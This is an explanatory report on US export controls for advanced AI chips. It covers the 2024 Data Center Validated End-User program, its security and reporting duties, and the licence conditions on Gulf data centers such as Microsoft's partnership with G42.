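# Security conditions on foreign data centers as the 2024 US alternative to controls built into AI chips

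## How US export controls on AI chips worked before the 2024 program

Advanced AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them from China's military. In October 2024 it began allowing foreign data centers that passed a government review to receive advanced chips without a separate export licence for each shipment, provided their operators accepted security, reporting and inspection duties. Officials also attached similar duties to individual licences, most visibly for large projects in the Gulf.

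In the same period, researchers were proposing a safeguard inside the chip that would report or limit where and how the chip runs. Both this safeguard and the 2024 program are ways to let powerful chips go abroad without losing control of them, so it is reasonable to compare them, although the government never presented its program as an alternative to the safeguard.

### What an export licence does

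An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the licensing rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a numbered list of controlled items and states which destinations require a licence for each one. When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS and other departments review the application and can approve it, approve it with conditions, or deny it.

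These rules also apply outside the United States, to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or machinery. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In 2020 the US government restricted TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories relied heavily on American equipment.

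How hard it is to get a licence depends on the review policy that BIS publishes alongside the licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. CSIS points out that what people call a ban on chip sales to China is a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. Under a "presumption of approval", the applicant should expect approval, but officials can still block a sale they object to.

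BIS also has only a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, which concludes that much of the agency's effectiveness depends on exporters' compliance departments. Its small staff limits any safeguard that requires officials to inspect sites in person.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The chip controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which started to take effect on 7 October 2022. BIS created control number 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. Shipments of these items to China needed a licence, and BIS said it would presume denial for most applications. It cited military and human rights concerns, saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic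 missiles, and to track its own citizens.

The new requirement did not affect buyers in Riyadh or Dubai, but that began to change the next summer. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips* reports that Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the government had imposed an additional licence requirement on some of its A100 and H100 chips for certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The company did not say which countries.

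The general rule followed in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, changed both the definition of a controlled chip and the list of countries.

The definition uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the top tier of control. A chip with a lower TPP is also in the top tier if it scores at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by combining a larger number of smaller chips.

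Under the 2023 update to the controls, a chip could need a regular licence, be eligible for an exception, or face no control at all, according to an explainer by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The most powerful data center chips, the ones that matter for large AI projects, needed the regular licence. The exception covered consumer chips and some less powerful data center chips.

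BIS extended that requirement from China and Macau to countries on three lists, which cover national security concerns (Country Group D:1), missile proliferation concerns (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). The arms embargo list has 24 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS exempted countries that also appear on certain lists of closer partners. In a filing with the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam among the places newly covered and noted that Israel was not. Nvidia's affected products included the A100, the H100 and any system built around them.

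The result, for the most powerful data center chips, looked like this:

| Destination or buyer | Licence needed? | Starting presumption |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Denial |
| Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and other listed countries without an embargo | Yes | Approval |
| A buyer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Yes | Denial |
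| Countries on none of the three lists, and exempt partners such as Israel | No | None |

BIS gave two reasons for requiring licences so far beyond China. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, particularly countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It also cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centers outside China. The Gulf states therefore came under the licence requirement largely because chips might pass through them to China.

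### Large orders from the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the wider licence requirement to bring in about 200 extra applications a year, but a single application can cover a very large number of chips. CSIS reports that by late 2024 a leading AI data center might hold as many as 100,000 Nvidia processors and cost billions of dollars, and the Gulf states wanted to build on a large scale.

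AJOT's *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, a reprint of a May 2024 Bloomberg report, says that US officials had delayed or left unanswered license applications for large shipments to the region, including sales to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, though "large" had no fixed definition. The delay was meant to give Washington time to develop a strategy for chips abroad, which included negotiating who would manage and secure the facilities where AI models are trained. Bloomberg attributed these details to unnamed people. On the record, the Commerce Department said only that it conducts extensive due diligence on the most advanced technologies.

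The buyers were hard to classify because they had ties to both the United States and China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia saw the United States as a key partner in AI, and their leading officials and companies had offered to keep Chinese supply chains separate or to give up Chinese technology altogether. Microsoft was investing $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and export licences were a major part of the negotiations. But Saudi Arabia had just made a deal with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, for a research and development center in Riyadh.

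Neither refusing such a buyer nor approving the sale without conditions would have worked well. Refusal would have gone against BIS's own published presumption of approval and turned away governments that were offering to cooperate. Unconditional approval would have allowed the shipment but left open what happened in the data center for years afterwards. BIS did not describe the dilemma in these terms; it is an inference from the review policy and from what Bloomberg's sources described.

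### Three ways to lose control

What could go wrong after delivery? Three different things, and a safeguard that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

Diversion is the movement of a chip from its approved owner or place to an unapproved one. Suppose a company in the Gulf buys 10,000 chips, installs 9,000 and sells the rest to a broker, who ships them to Shenzhen. The sale to the broker is illegal, but enforcement depends on someone noticing it. Similar smuggling was already under way by January 2024, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

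An inspector cannot detect remote access by counting chips, because none of them move. The same company could install all 10,000 and rent half of them over the internet to a Chinese AI developer, which would use them to train a model. The 2023 rule addressed part of this problem by requiring a licence for a Chinese-owned cloud company to buy the chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security sought public comment on the harder case, in which a non-Chinese cloud company has a Chinese customer. It asked what further regulation might be needed and how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful model.

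Another risk is theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. If an American company runs its newest model in the Gulf data center, a technician could copy the weights and carry them out of the building. Whoever receives them would have the trained model without paying to train it, even though no chip has moved and no forbidden customer has rented one.

BIS cited diversion and remote access, but not stolen weights, as its reasons for adding countries to its list in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* mentions both of those risks, along with the worry that buyers might use the chips to develop military equipment.

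### The facility or the chip

Safeguards against these risks can be built into the chips or applied to the data centers that house them. A facility-based condition is a duty that a data center operator accepts in return for permission to receive chips. For example, the operator might agree to let US officials into the building to check that the chips are still there and see who is using them.

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. CNAS describes one such mechanism, an "operating license", under which the chip would regularly need a new digital key from the manufacturer or a regulator. If it turned out that the owner had obtained the chip in violation of export rules, the issuer could withhold the next key and the chip would stop working, as some commercial software does when a subscription lapses.

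A facility-based condition depends on the operator's honesty and the inspector's diligence, while an on-chip mechanism has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. CNAS cautioned that existing security features would need strengthening before anyone could rely on them against a determined opponent.

In October 2023, a year before it created the data center program, BIS was treating both that approach and on-chip controls as open questions. Its rule that month asked about cloud customers and invited proposals for hardware limits that would stop people from combining large numbers of chips to train the most capable models. Chips with such limits might then be exempt from the controls entirely.

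### An older program for trusted buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a model for the facility-based approach. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created the status of "validated end-user" for companies in China on 19 June 2007, and BIS added India that October. The purpose was to spare trusted civilian buyers and their suppliers repeated applications for individual licences. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *U.S.-India Partnership* that the program was voluntary. A company applied, or an exporter applied on its behalf, and a group of US agencies called the End-User Review Committee reviewed the company. Once approved, the company could receive specified items at specified sites without a licence for each shipment. Approved companies included the Chinese operations of the American firms AMD and Applied Materials.

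BIS kept this framework when it published the data center program in the Federal Register (2024) on 2 October 2024. It renamed the existing version "General VEU" and added "Data Center VEU", with extra requirements for data centers. The new status was available only in countries where advanced chips already needed a licence, excluding those under an arms embargo.

The program therefore eased an existing requirement and added no new prohibition. If a data center in Abu Dhabi never applied, its suppliers could still seek ordinary licences, with the same presumption of approval as before. BIS specified that a refusal would trigger "no new license requirement" and would not make the applicant ineligible for individual licences. The security, reporting and inspection duties applied to operators who chose to accept them in exchange for the faster route.

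## What the October 2024 data center rule required

BIS issued the Data Center VEU program as a final rule without first inviting public comment, as US export control law allows, and operators could apply immediately. An operator that wanted the status had to let four government departments review its business, customer list and security arrangements. If they approved, the operator had continuing duties for as long as it held the status.

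The document consists of a preamble, in which BIS explains what it intends, and regulatory text, which changes the law. The two differ on several points in the version printed in the Federal Register, and only the regulatory text directly binds an operator.

### Which operators, countries and goods qualified

As in the original 2007 program, either the operator or a supplier could apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, which dates from that program, also let the US government nominate a company, which could decline. BIS set no minimum size and did not restrict the program to American companies.

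Eligibility followed the existing licence requirement, so the program was open to data centers in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. Operators in Israel did not need it because the requirement did not apply there. Each approval covered one country, so an operator with sites in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi needed two approvals.

The eligible goods went well beyond chips. An approved operator could receive anything on BIS's control list that needed a licence for that country and was necessary for a data center, including software and technical information. BIS made three exclusions:

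- goods it controls because they could contribute to missiles
- goods it controls for crime-control reasons
- "600 series" items, which are military goods on BIS's own list

The rule also barred operators from using the goods for any activity covered by part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, among other things, and dealings with certain listed parties. BIS had gone further for validated companies in China, allowing only civil uses, but it did not repeat that wording for data centers.

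### What the operator had to disclose

Every applicant for validated end-user status, old or new, had to submit basic information: the company's names and addresses, its ownership, its ties to governments or militaries, the goods it wanted and the exact places where it would use them. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement promising that it would follow the program's rules and let US officials conduct on-site reviews.

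Data centers had to supply ten more items:

1. The controlled goods the data center needed, and why it needed them.
2. Any business or corporate relationship with government or military organizations.
3. Any such relationship with companies on the Entity List (foreign parties that need a special licence to receive US goods) or on BIS's list of military end users.
4. The physical and "logical" security at each site. Logical security means control over who can log in. BIS gave round-the-clock monitoring and outside monitoring firms as examples.
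5. The policies that decided which employees could enter the data center or log in to its systems.
6. A list of current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented the operator from giving one.
7. An information security plan.
8. A description of the network and of the companies providing services to it.
9. A supply-chain plan for keeping out Chinese equipment and Chinese vendors.
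10. The operator's export control training and compliance program.

The information security plan was the largest of these, with six parts. The operator had to provide plans for cybersecurity, for logging and monitoring activity on its systems, for personnel security, and for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to show its standard configuration and explain how it checked customers' identities and managed their access.

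The remaining part, the technology control plan, had to state how much computing power each intended use required. If an operator requested 20,000 chips but listed only 4,000 for training an Arabic language model and 500 for analyzing hospital scans, a reviewer could see that 15,500 had no stated purpose. The plan would be less useful against an operator that exaggerated its needs, since outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips a model requires.

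Applicants who read only the preamble would have had a somewhat different picture of these requirements:

| Subject | Preamble | Regulatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity plan | Must include compliance with "relevant NIST standards" | Must exist; no standard named |
| Ties to listed parties | Also covers sanctions lists kept by the Treasury and State departments | Covers BIS's two lists |
| Supply chain | No "prohibited" technology or vendors | No Chinese-origin equipment and no Chinese vendors |
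| Host-government assurance | The operator's government will need to give one | Not mentioned |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that publishes widely used guidance on computer security. The gaps in the regulation probably mattered little during the application, because BIS could ask for more information and the reviewing departments could reject an applicant whose answers were inadequate. They would have mattered more in a later dispute, because an operator accused of ignoring a NIST standard could reply that the regulation never mentioned one, unless BIS had written the standard into that operator's approval.

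Data center applicants still had to submit more than earlier applicants had. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS acknowledged the data center program had more barriers to entry than the general one, whose members included the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

### How the committee decided

The completed file went to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, other agencies. Under procedures that BIS carried over from 2007, the committee had to vote unanimously to approve an operator or to add goods to an existing approval, but it needed only a majority to remove either one.

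A department that disagreed with the outcome could appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it could with an ordinary license application. Departments in favor of an application could therefore challenge a lone objection.

The committee had 30 calendar days to decide, but the process could take longer. The count began only when every agency on the committee had received the complete application, and it stopped whenever the committee was waiting for the applicant to answer a question. BIS set no deadline for getting an application to count as complete.

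Members weighed the operator's record of complying with export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent the diversion and misuse of computing power. They could also require an official site visit before approval. Some factors were outside the operator's control, including the strength of the host country's export controls and its support for international export control agreements.

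The operator also had no control over the host government's assurance. According to the preamble, the committee would consider whether the host country had promised the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely, and an interested operator's government would have to approach the Commerce and State departments to make that promise. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), was less firm, saying that the program "may include" government assurances. If officials followed the preamble, a data center with excellent security could still be rejected because its government had not made the promise, or not in terms US officials would accept.

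### The approval letter and its conditions

If the committee approved, BIS sent the operator a letter stating which goods it could receive and on what conditions. BIS said it would tailor the conditions to the risks of each case, and it gave five examples of what an operator might have to promise:

- to put physical and logical security requirements in place
- to deny access to people working for entities or countries of concern
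- to deny access to any national working for, or on behalf of, a party on the Entity List
- to ensure that US officials could inspect the site as necessary to check that it was meeting its conditions
- not to provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern

These were examples, and BIS could drop some or add others. The last one, on remote access, refers to thresholds, which suggests that BIS expected to allow some sales of computing power to such customers but limit the amount. The rule does not set that limit, so it would have had to come from the letter or another regulation.

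BIS also added each approved operator to a public list in the export regulations, which gives the company's name, its approved goods and the addresses where it may use them. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a shipment needed no licence if the goods, company name and address all matched the entry. The authorization would not cover a shipment to the same company at a different address.

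The conditions were in the letter, and BIS did not commit to publishing the letters. A supplier or researcher could therefore look up where an approved operator was allowed to put its chips, but not what it had promised about guards or customers. On the day the rule took effect, the list had eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all under the older general program.

### Duties once the chips arrived

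Before the first shipment, the supplier had to obtain a written certification from the operator covering its use of the goods and its compliance with the program. The supplier also had to notify the operator in writing of what it was sending under the authorization, either for each shipment or for several at once, on a schedule the two agreed in advance. Both had to keep these records, which BIS could compare with the operator's own account.

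The operator then had to report to BIS every six months. Under the regulation, which BIS also publishes on its own site as BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, each report had to include, "as appropriate":

- a current inventory of the goods received
- the dates on which they arrived, and who received them
- a description of how the operator was using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of each one's use

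The report covering January to June was due on 15 July, and the report covering July to December was due on 15 January. Suppliers that shipped from one foreign country to another had to file on the same dates, giving the recipient's name and address, the country, and the type, quantity and value of the goods. BIS did not require six-monthly reports from suppliers that shipped directly from the United States, but they also had to keep records and show them on request.

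Two provisions let officials visit. The regulation's section on reviews allows BIS to examine records on site, including the certifications and the information in the six-monthly reports. The statement every applicant signed is broader and allows on-site reviews to verify compliance with the conditions of the authorization. An official who wanted to count chips in their racks or watch how guards checked visitors would have relied mainly on that statement and on any inspection condition in the approval letter. Neither provision sets a number of visits per year.

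The operator could use the chips only at its own facility. Within the country, it could transfer them only to another of its own approved sites, not to another company, even one that was also an approved operator. Sending anything to another country required separate permission from BIS. Companies in the general program could also use goods at a facility they did not own if they showed that they had effective control over it.

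### How an approval could end

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. It also treated everything in the application as a "continuing representation", meaning that the operator was still vouching for it after approval. The operator had to tell BIS promptly about any change material to the authorization, which could include a new shareholder or a replacement security contractor. An operator that failed to report such a change could be in breach even if its application had been accurate when signed.

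BIS has used its power to remove companies from the general program. In December 2024 it removed three in the same rule that added 140 names to the Entity List, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). It withdrew more approvals the following year in its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. Revocation stops future shipments under the authorization but does not bring back chips that have already arrived, so the threat of losing access to new chips may be weaker once an operator has filled its building.

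If BIS stopped requiring a licence for a particular chip in the host country, the operator's duties for chips of that type also lapsed, including for those it already had. The operator remained responsible for earlier violations, and BIS could still review the old records. The program imposed these duties in exchange for relief from the licence requirement, so they ended when the requirement did. But a chip that BIS decontrols because newer ones have overtaken it may still be useful to a military, and nobody would then have to report where it was.

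The program's status had become unclear by December 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on remote access, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had amended the data center program. Gayed (2026) wrote in an investor newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that this removed the Data Center VEU framework from the regulations. That may be right, but BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the program, and rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule would not necessarily abolish a program that predates it. If the 2024 version survives, more countries now qualify for it. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

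### One operator from application to first report

Suppose a Saudi company wants 8,000 advanced AI chips for a data center in Riyadh. The company and the numbers are invented, but the steps and deadlines come from the October 2024 rule.

The company applies in October, but BIS finds the company's customer list incomplete. Every agency on the committee finally has a complete file on 2 December, which starts the 30 days. On 12 December the committee asks who owns one of the customers, which stops the count with 20 days left. The company answers on 6 January, so the committee has until 26 January. The Saudi government has meanwhile given its assurance, and all the departments vote yes.

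BIS sends the approval letter and adds the company, with its Riyadh address, to the public list in February. A server maker in Taiwan gets the company's certification, notifies the company of the shipment and delivers the 8,000 chips on 1 March. By the end of June the company is renting computing power to twelve customers.

The company's first report is due on 15 July and covers the period to 30 June. In it, the company says it received 8,000 chips on 1 March, names the employee who took delivery, confirms that all the chips are still in Riyadh, and describes what each customer is doing with them. The server maker files its own report by the same date.

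How much of this could BIS establish for itself?

| What the operator reports | What BIS could check independently | What BIS had to take from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| It received 8,000 chips | The server maker's report and shipping records | Very little |
| All 8,000 are still in Riyadh | A count on site, if officials made one | The inventory, whenever no official was there |
| It has twelve customers | Whether any of the names were on a US government list | Whether there was a thirteenth, and often who was behind the twelve |
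| Each customer's use of the chips | Some of it, from system logs examined on site | The description of the work, and the logs themselves |
| Guards and access controls are in place | What an inspector could see during a visit | What happened the rest of the year |

This division of the facts is an inference from the powers the rule gave BIS, not something the rule itself sets out. The strongest check is on deliveries, because two companies report the same number and a dishonest operator would need the supplier's help to change it. The checks are weaker once the chips are in the building, because nearly all the information then comes from the operator, and officials can test it only by visiting or by learning something from another source.

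The reporting schedule also leaves long gaps. If the company sells 500 chips to a broker on 2 July, its July report can truthfully show all 8,000 in place, because the reporting period ended on 30 June. The next report is not due until 15 January, more than six months after the sale. If the company lies in that report, an official who never visits Riyadh may not be able to tell, though a single count of the chips could expose the lie and cost the company its approval.

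### What the rule left open

An operator had to describe its security, and the committee decided whether the description was good enough. BIS set no numerical security standard, such as a required number of guards or a maximum time for reporting a break-in, and no test that a network had to pass. The preamble referred to NIST standards, but NIST publishes many of them and BIS did not say which were relevant.

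Tailored letters allowed BIS to ask for less protection at a data center that serves hospitals than at one that trains the newest American models. But a company deciding whether to spend heavily on a secure building in Riyadh could not tell from the rule how secure it had to be, and two companies with similar buildings might receive different conditions without ever finding out. When BIS announced the program, it said that further regulation and guidance were on the way, and BIS (2025) set out much more detailed standards in January.

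BIS also did not say whether a leased hall in someone else's building counted as an operator's "own facility", which matters because operators commonly rent space. It did not say what a host government had to promise, or what would happen if the government broke that promise. Model weights do not appear in the ten application items or the five example conditions, although good physical and network security would make the weights harder to steal. BIS did not ask for any location-reporting or usage-limiting function in the chips themselves. It could perhaps have added one as a tailored condition, but nothing in the rule suggests that it planned to.

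BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, a figure it gave in the section on paperwork without saying what period it covered. By comparison, it had forecast about 200 extra licence applications a year from the wider controls of 2023. Ten applications could still have covered a great deal of computing power, because one application could list several sites and the rule did not limit the number of chips an approved operator could receive.

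## Security conditions in individual licences for Gulf data centers

While BIS was preparing the Data Center VEU program, American companies were applying for individual licences to send chips to the Gulf, and officials attached security conditions to those licences too. The best-documented case is Microsoft's partnership with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, which began six months before the October 2024 rule.

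### How a licence condition works

A condition is a term that BIS writes into an individual licence, alongside the number of chips, the recipient and the stated use. Suppose BIS allows the export of 5,000 chips to a site in Abu Dhabi on condition that nobody employed by a Chinese company enters the building. If the licence holder lets such a person in, it violates the licence, even though the shipment was legal.

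Unlike a validated end-user, a company that relies on individual licences has to apply again once it has used up its allowed quantity. This lets BIS rewrite the conditions each time but makes it hard for the company to plan a large site.

An individual licence can also place the security duties on a different company. Under the data center program, the operator was responsible to BIS, but an individual licence mainly binds its holder, often the exporter, which may have no control over the facility where the chips are installed. This problem did not arise with Microsoft's UAE licence, because Microsoft both held the licence and ran the facility.

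BIS publishes a list of validated end-users but does not normally publish individual licences. Outsiders know about the Gulf licences mainly from company statements, officials' remarks and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### G42's ties to China

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have made it much harder for the company to buy American technology. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that G42 had relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, and that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported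 China's military. G42 denied having such connections, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

By then G42 had said it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times in late 2023, as quoted in Fortune (2024). The company then sold its Chinese investments, and Gallagher said he was glad to see it reduce them.

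CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes what American researchers heard when they visited the UAE in late 2024 and tried to find out how far the separation had gone. A G42 representative valued the Chinese hardware the company was scrapping at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value with age. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

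The researchers were less convinced by the sale of the investments. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. If so, Sheikh Tahnoon, who is also G42's chairman, still had influence over the shares after the sale. There is better evidence that the equipment was removed, because an outside company says its staff saw it happen, though that company was also G42's business partner.

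### The April 2024 agreement

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, along with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

Neither company published the text. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* reported several of its terms at the time:

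- G42 would stop using Huawei telecom equipment.
- G42 would ask permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or militaries.
- G42 would not use the technology for surveillance.
- Microsoft could audit how G42 used its technology.

Microsoft executives gave more detail the following month in Reuters' *Microsoft, G42 deal could transfer US AI tech abroad*. G42 would have to check who its customers were and would not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on UAE courts. Microsoft said it could then seize G42's assets in many countries.

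These terms gave Microsoft a way to control G42, but they gave the US government no direct claim against the company. The US and UAE governments had not signed a separate agreement. Enforcement would depend on Microsoft taking action against a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion and whose board its president, Brad Smith, was joining. But Microsoft had a reason to be strict, because it would need the Commerce Department's approval to send more chips.

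The agreement was not an export licence. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told The New York Times that it did not authorize the transfer of AI models or the processors used to develop AI applications. In the first phase, G42 would use computing power in a data center run by Microsoft. In a later phase, which the companies had yet to negotiate, chips and model weights could go to the UAE.

Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt model weights while a model was running, and that the most promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was therefore considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area inside the data center that would hold the chips and weights and that few people could enter.

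### Objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the China committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They said that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They also pointed out that the UAE's president had recently traveled to Beijing and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI.

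McCaul and Moolenaar wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese government and military before any technology went to the company, but they did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal. They said the second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than the first, and they objected that the partnership was moving ahead without "clearly defined regulations in place".

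Officials defended the deal mainly as a way to pull G42 away from China. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, had called it a "positive development" in June because it pushed out Huawei, Fortune reported. Raimondo had said the department had received extensive briefings and was comfortable with the agreement.

The direct replies to the July letter were brief. Alper and Bing (2024), in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal*, quoted Microsoft as saying that national security would remain "a principal priority" and that it was working closely with the government. A National Security Council spokesperson said the administration was in regular contact with lawmakers about the risks. Neither statement included a commitment to carry out the intelligence assessment.

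Microsoft later said it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response. This is compatible with the lawmakers' complaint, because their letter acknowledged "numerous productive conversations with Microsoft" and they were requesting information from the executive branch.

### The licence for Microsoft's UAE facility

The first detailed account of a licence was Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), which reported on 7 December that the US government had approved chip exports to a facility Microsoft operated in the UAE. One unnamed source dated the approval to September, shortly before BIS published the Data Center VEU rule. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

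According to the sources, the licence required Microsoft to keep personnel from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List out of the facility. For China, this covered people physically in the country, its government, and anyone working for an organization headquartered there. According to one source, the licence also barred people under Treasury Department sanctions. It prohibited using the facility and its chips to train models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

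The access rules would make it harder for an outsider to steal weights or tamper with equipment. The training ban dealt with remote access, because it applied to customers who might never visit the UAE. As Axios described it, the ban covered only training, and it is unclear from the Axios report whether Microsoft could rent chips to a Chinese company that wanted to run a model it had already trained. Axios also did not mention chip counts, inspections or regular reporting, but the licence may still have required them, since the sources described only part of it.

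The reported terms closely resemble the October 2024 rule's example conditions on access and computing power. BIS seems to have drawn on the same ideas for both, though no official has said that one was modelled on the other.

If someone at G42 let a barred customer train a model on the chips, Microsoft would have to answer to BIS because it held the licence. Microsoft could then audit G42 and seek penalties under their assurance agreement.

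The CSIS researchers toured a data center that served the partnership. Company representatives told them that its security matched typical US commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. They questioned whether that standard would be enough as AI systems became more capable and foreign governments tried harder to break in. The visit could not establish what the licence required. The UAE embassy had helped arrange some of the researchers' meetings.

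### New approvals in 2025

Microsoft (2025) gave the first public figures for its UAE licences in a statement that November. Later the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The A100 and GB300 in the table are Nvidia chips.

| Approval | Quantity | Publicly stated conditions | Type of source |
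|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, under President Biden | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | "Strong" cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions | Company statement |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | "Updated and stringent technology safeguards" | Company statement |
| G42, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Government statement |
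| Humain, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | The same | Government statement |

The quantities for G42 and Humain are counted in GB300s, which are much more powerful than the A100s used to measure Microsoft's, so comparing the raw numbers greatly understates G42's and Humain's share. Microsoft's two figures total 81,900 A100-equivalents, nearly four times the amount under its Biden-era licences alone.

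Smith said the approvals were "not just acts of faith" and that Microsoft had met strict conditions to ensure the chips "stay under our control", according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft did not explain how the safeguards for the September licences differed from those for the earlier licences.

G42 had to wait longer than American companies such as Oracle. In October 2025 the US government approved exports to the UAE for those companies but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 had obtained licences for Nvidia chips under Biden, and a spokesperson said it had built its security "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions".

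Semafor described some of those measures. G42 physically separates its computing equipment from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an attacker cannot reach the servers through a poorly secured camera. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers. It also monitors activity inside the facilities, including changes in computing use that might mean a customer is building a very large model. That monitoring could help address the risks of remote access, but G42 runs the system, so the system's value to BIS depends on what G42 has to report and whether officials can check the data.

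Investment was also part of the negotiations, so the delay does not prove that US officials found these measures inadequate. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The timing of a company's approval is therefore weak evidence of how secure its data centers were.

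### What remained secret

When the Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42 and Humain, it said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This wording suggests that some details were still under discussion. The department did not say how often the companies had to report, which customers they could serve, or whether inspectors would visit.

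*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, recommended publicizing the requirements as part of a clear plan for AI exports to the Gulf. Publishing them would show other companies what they had to build and let outsiders judge whether G42 and Humain faced the same demands as Microsoft.

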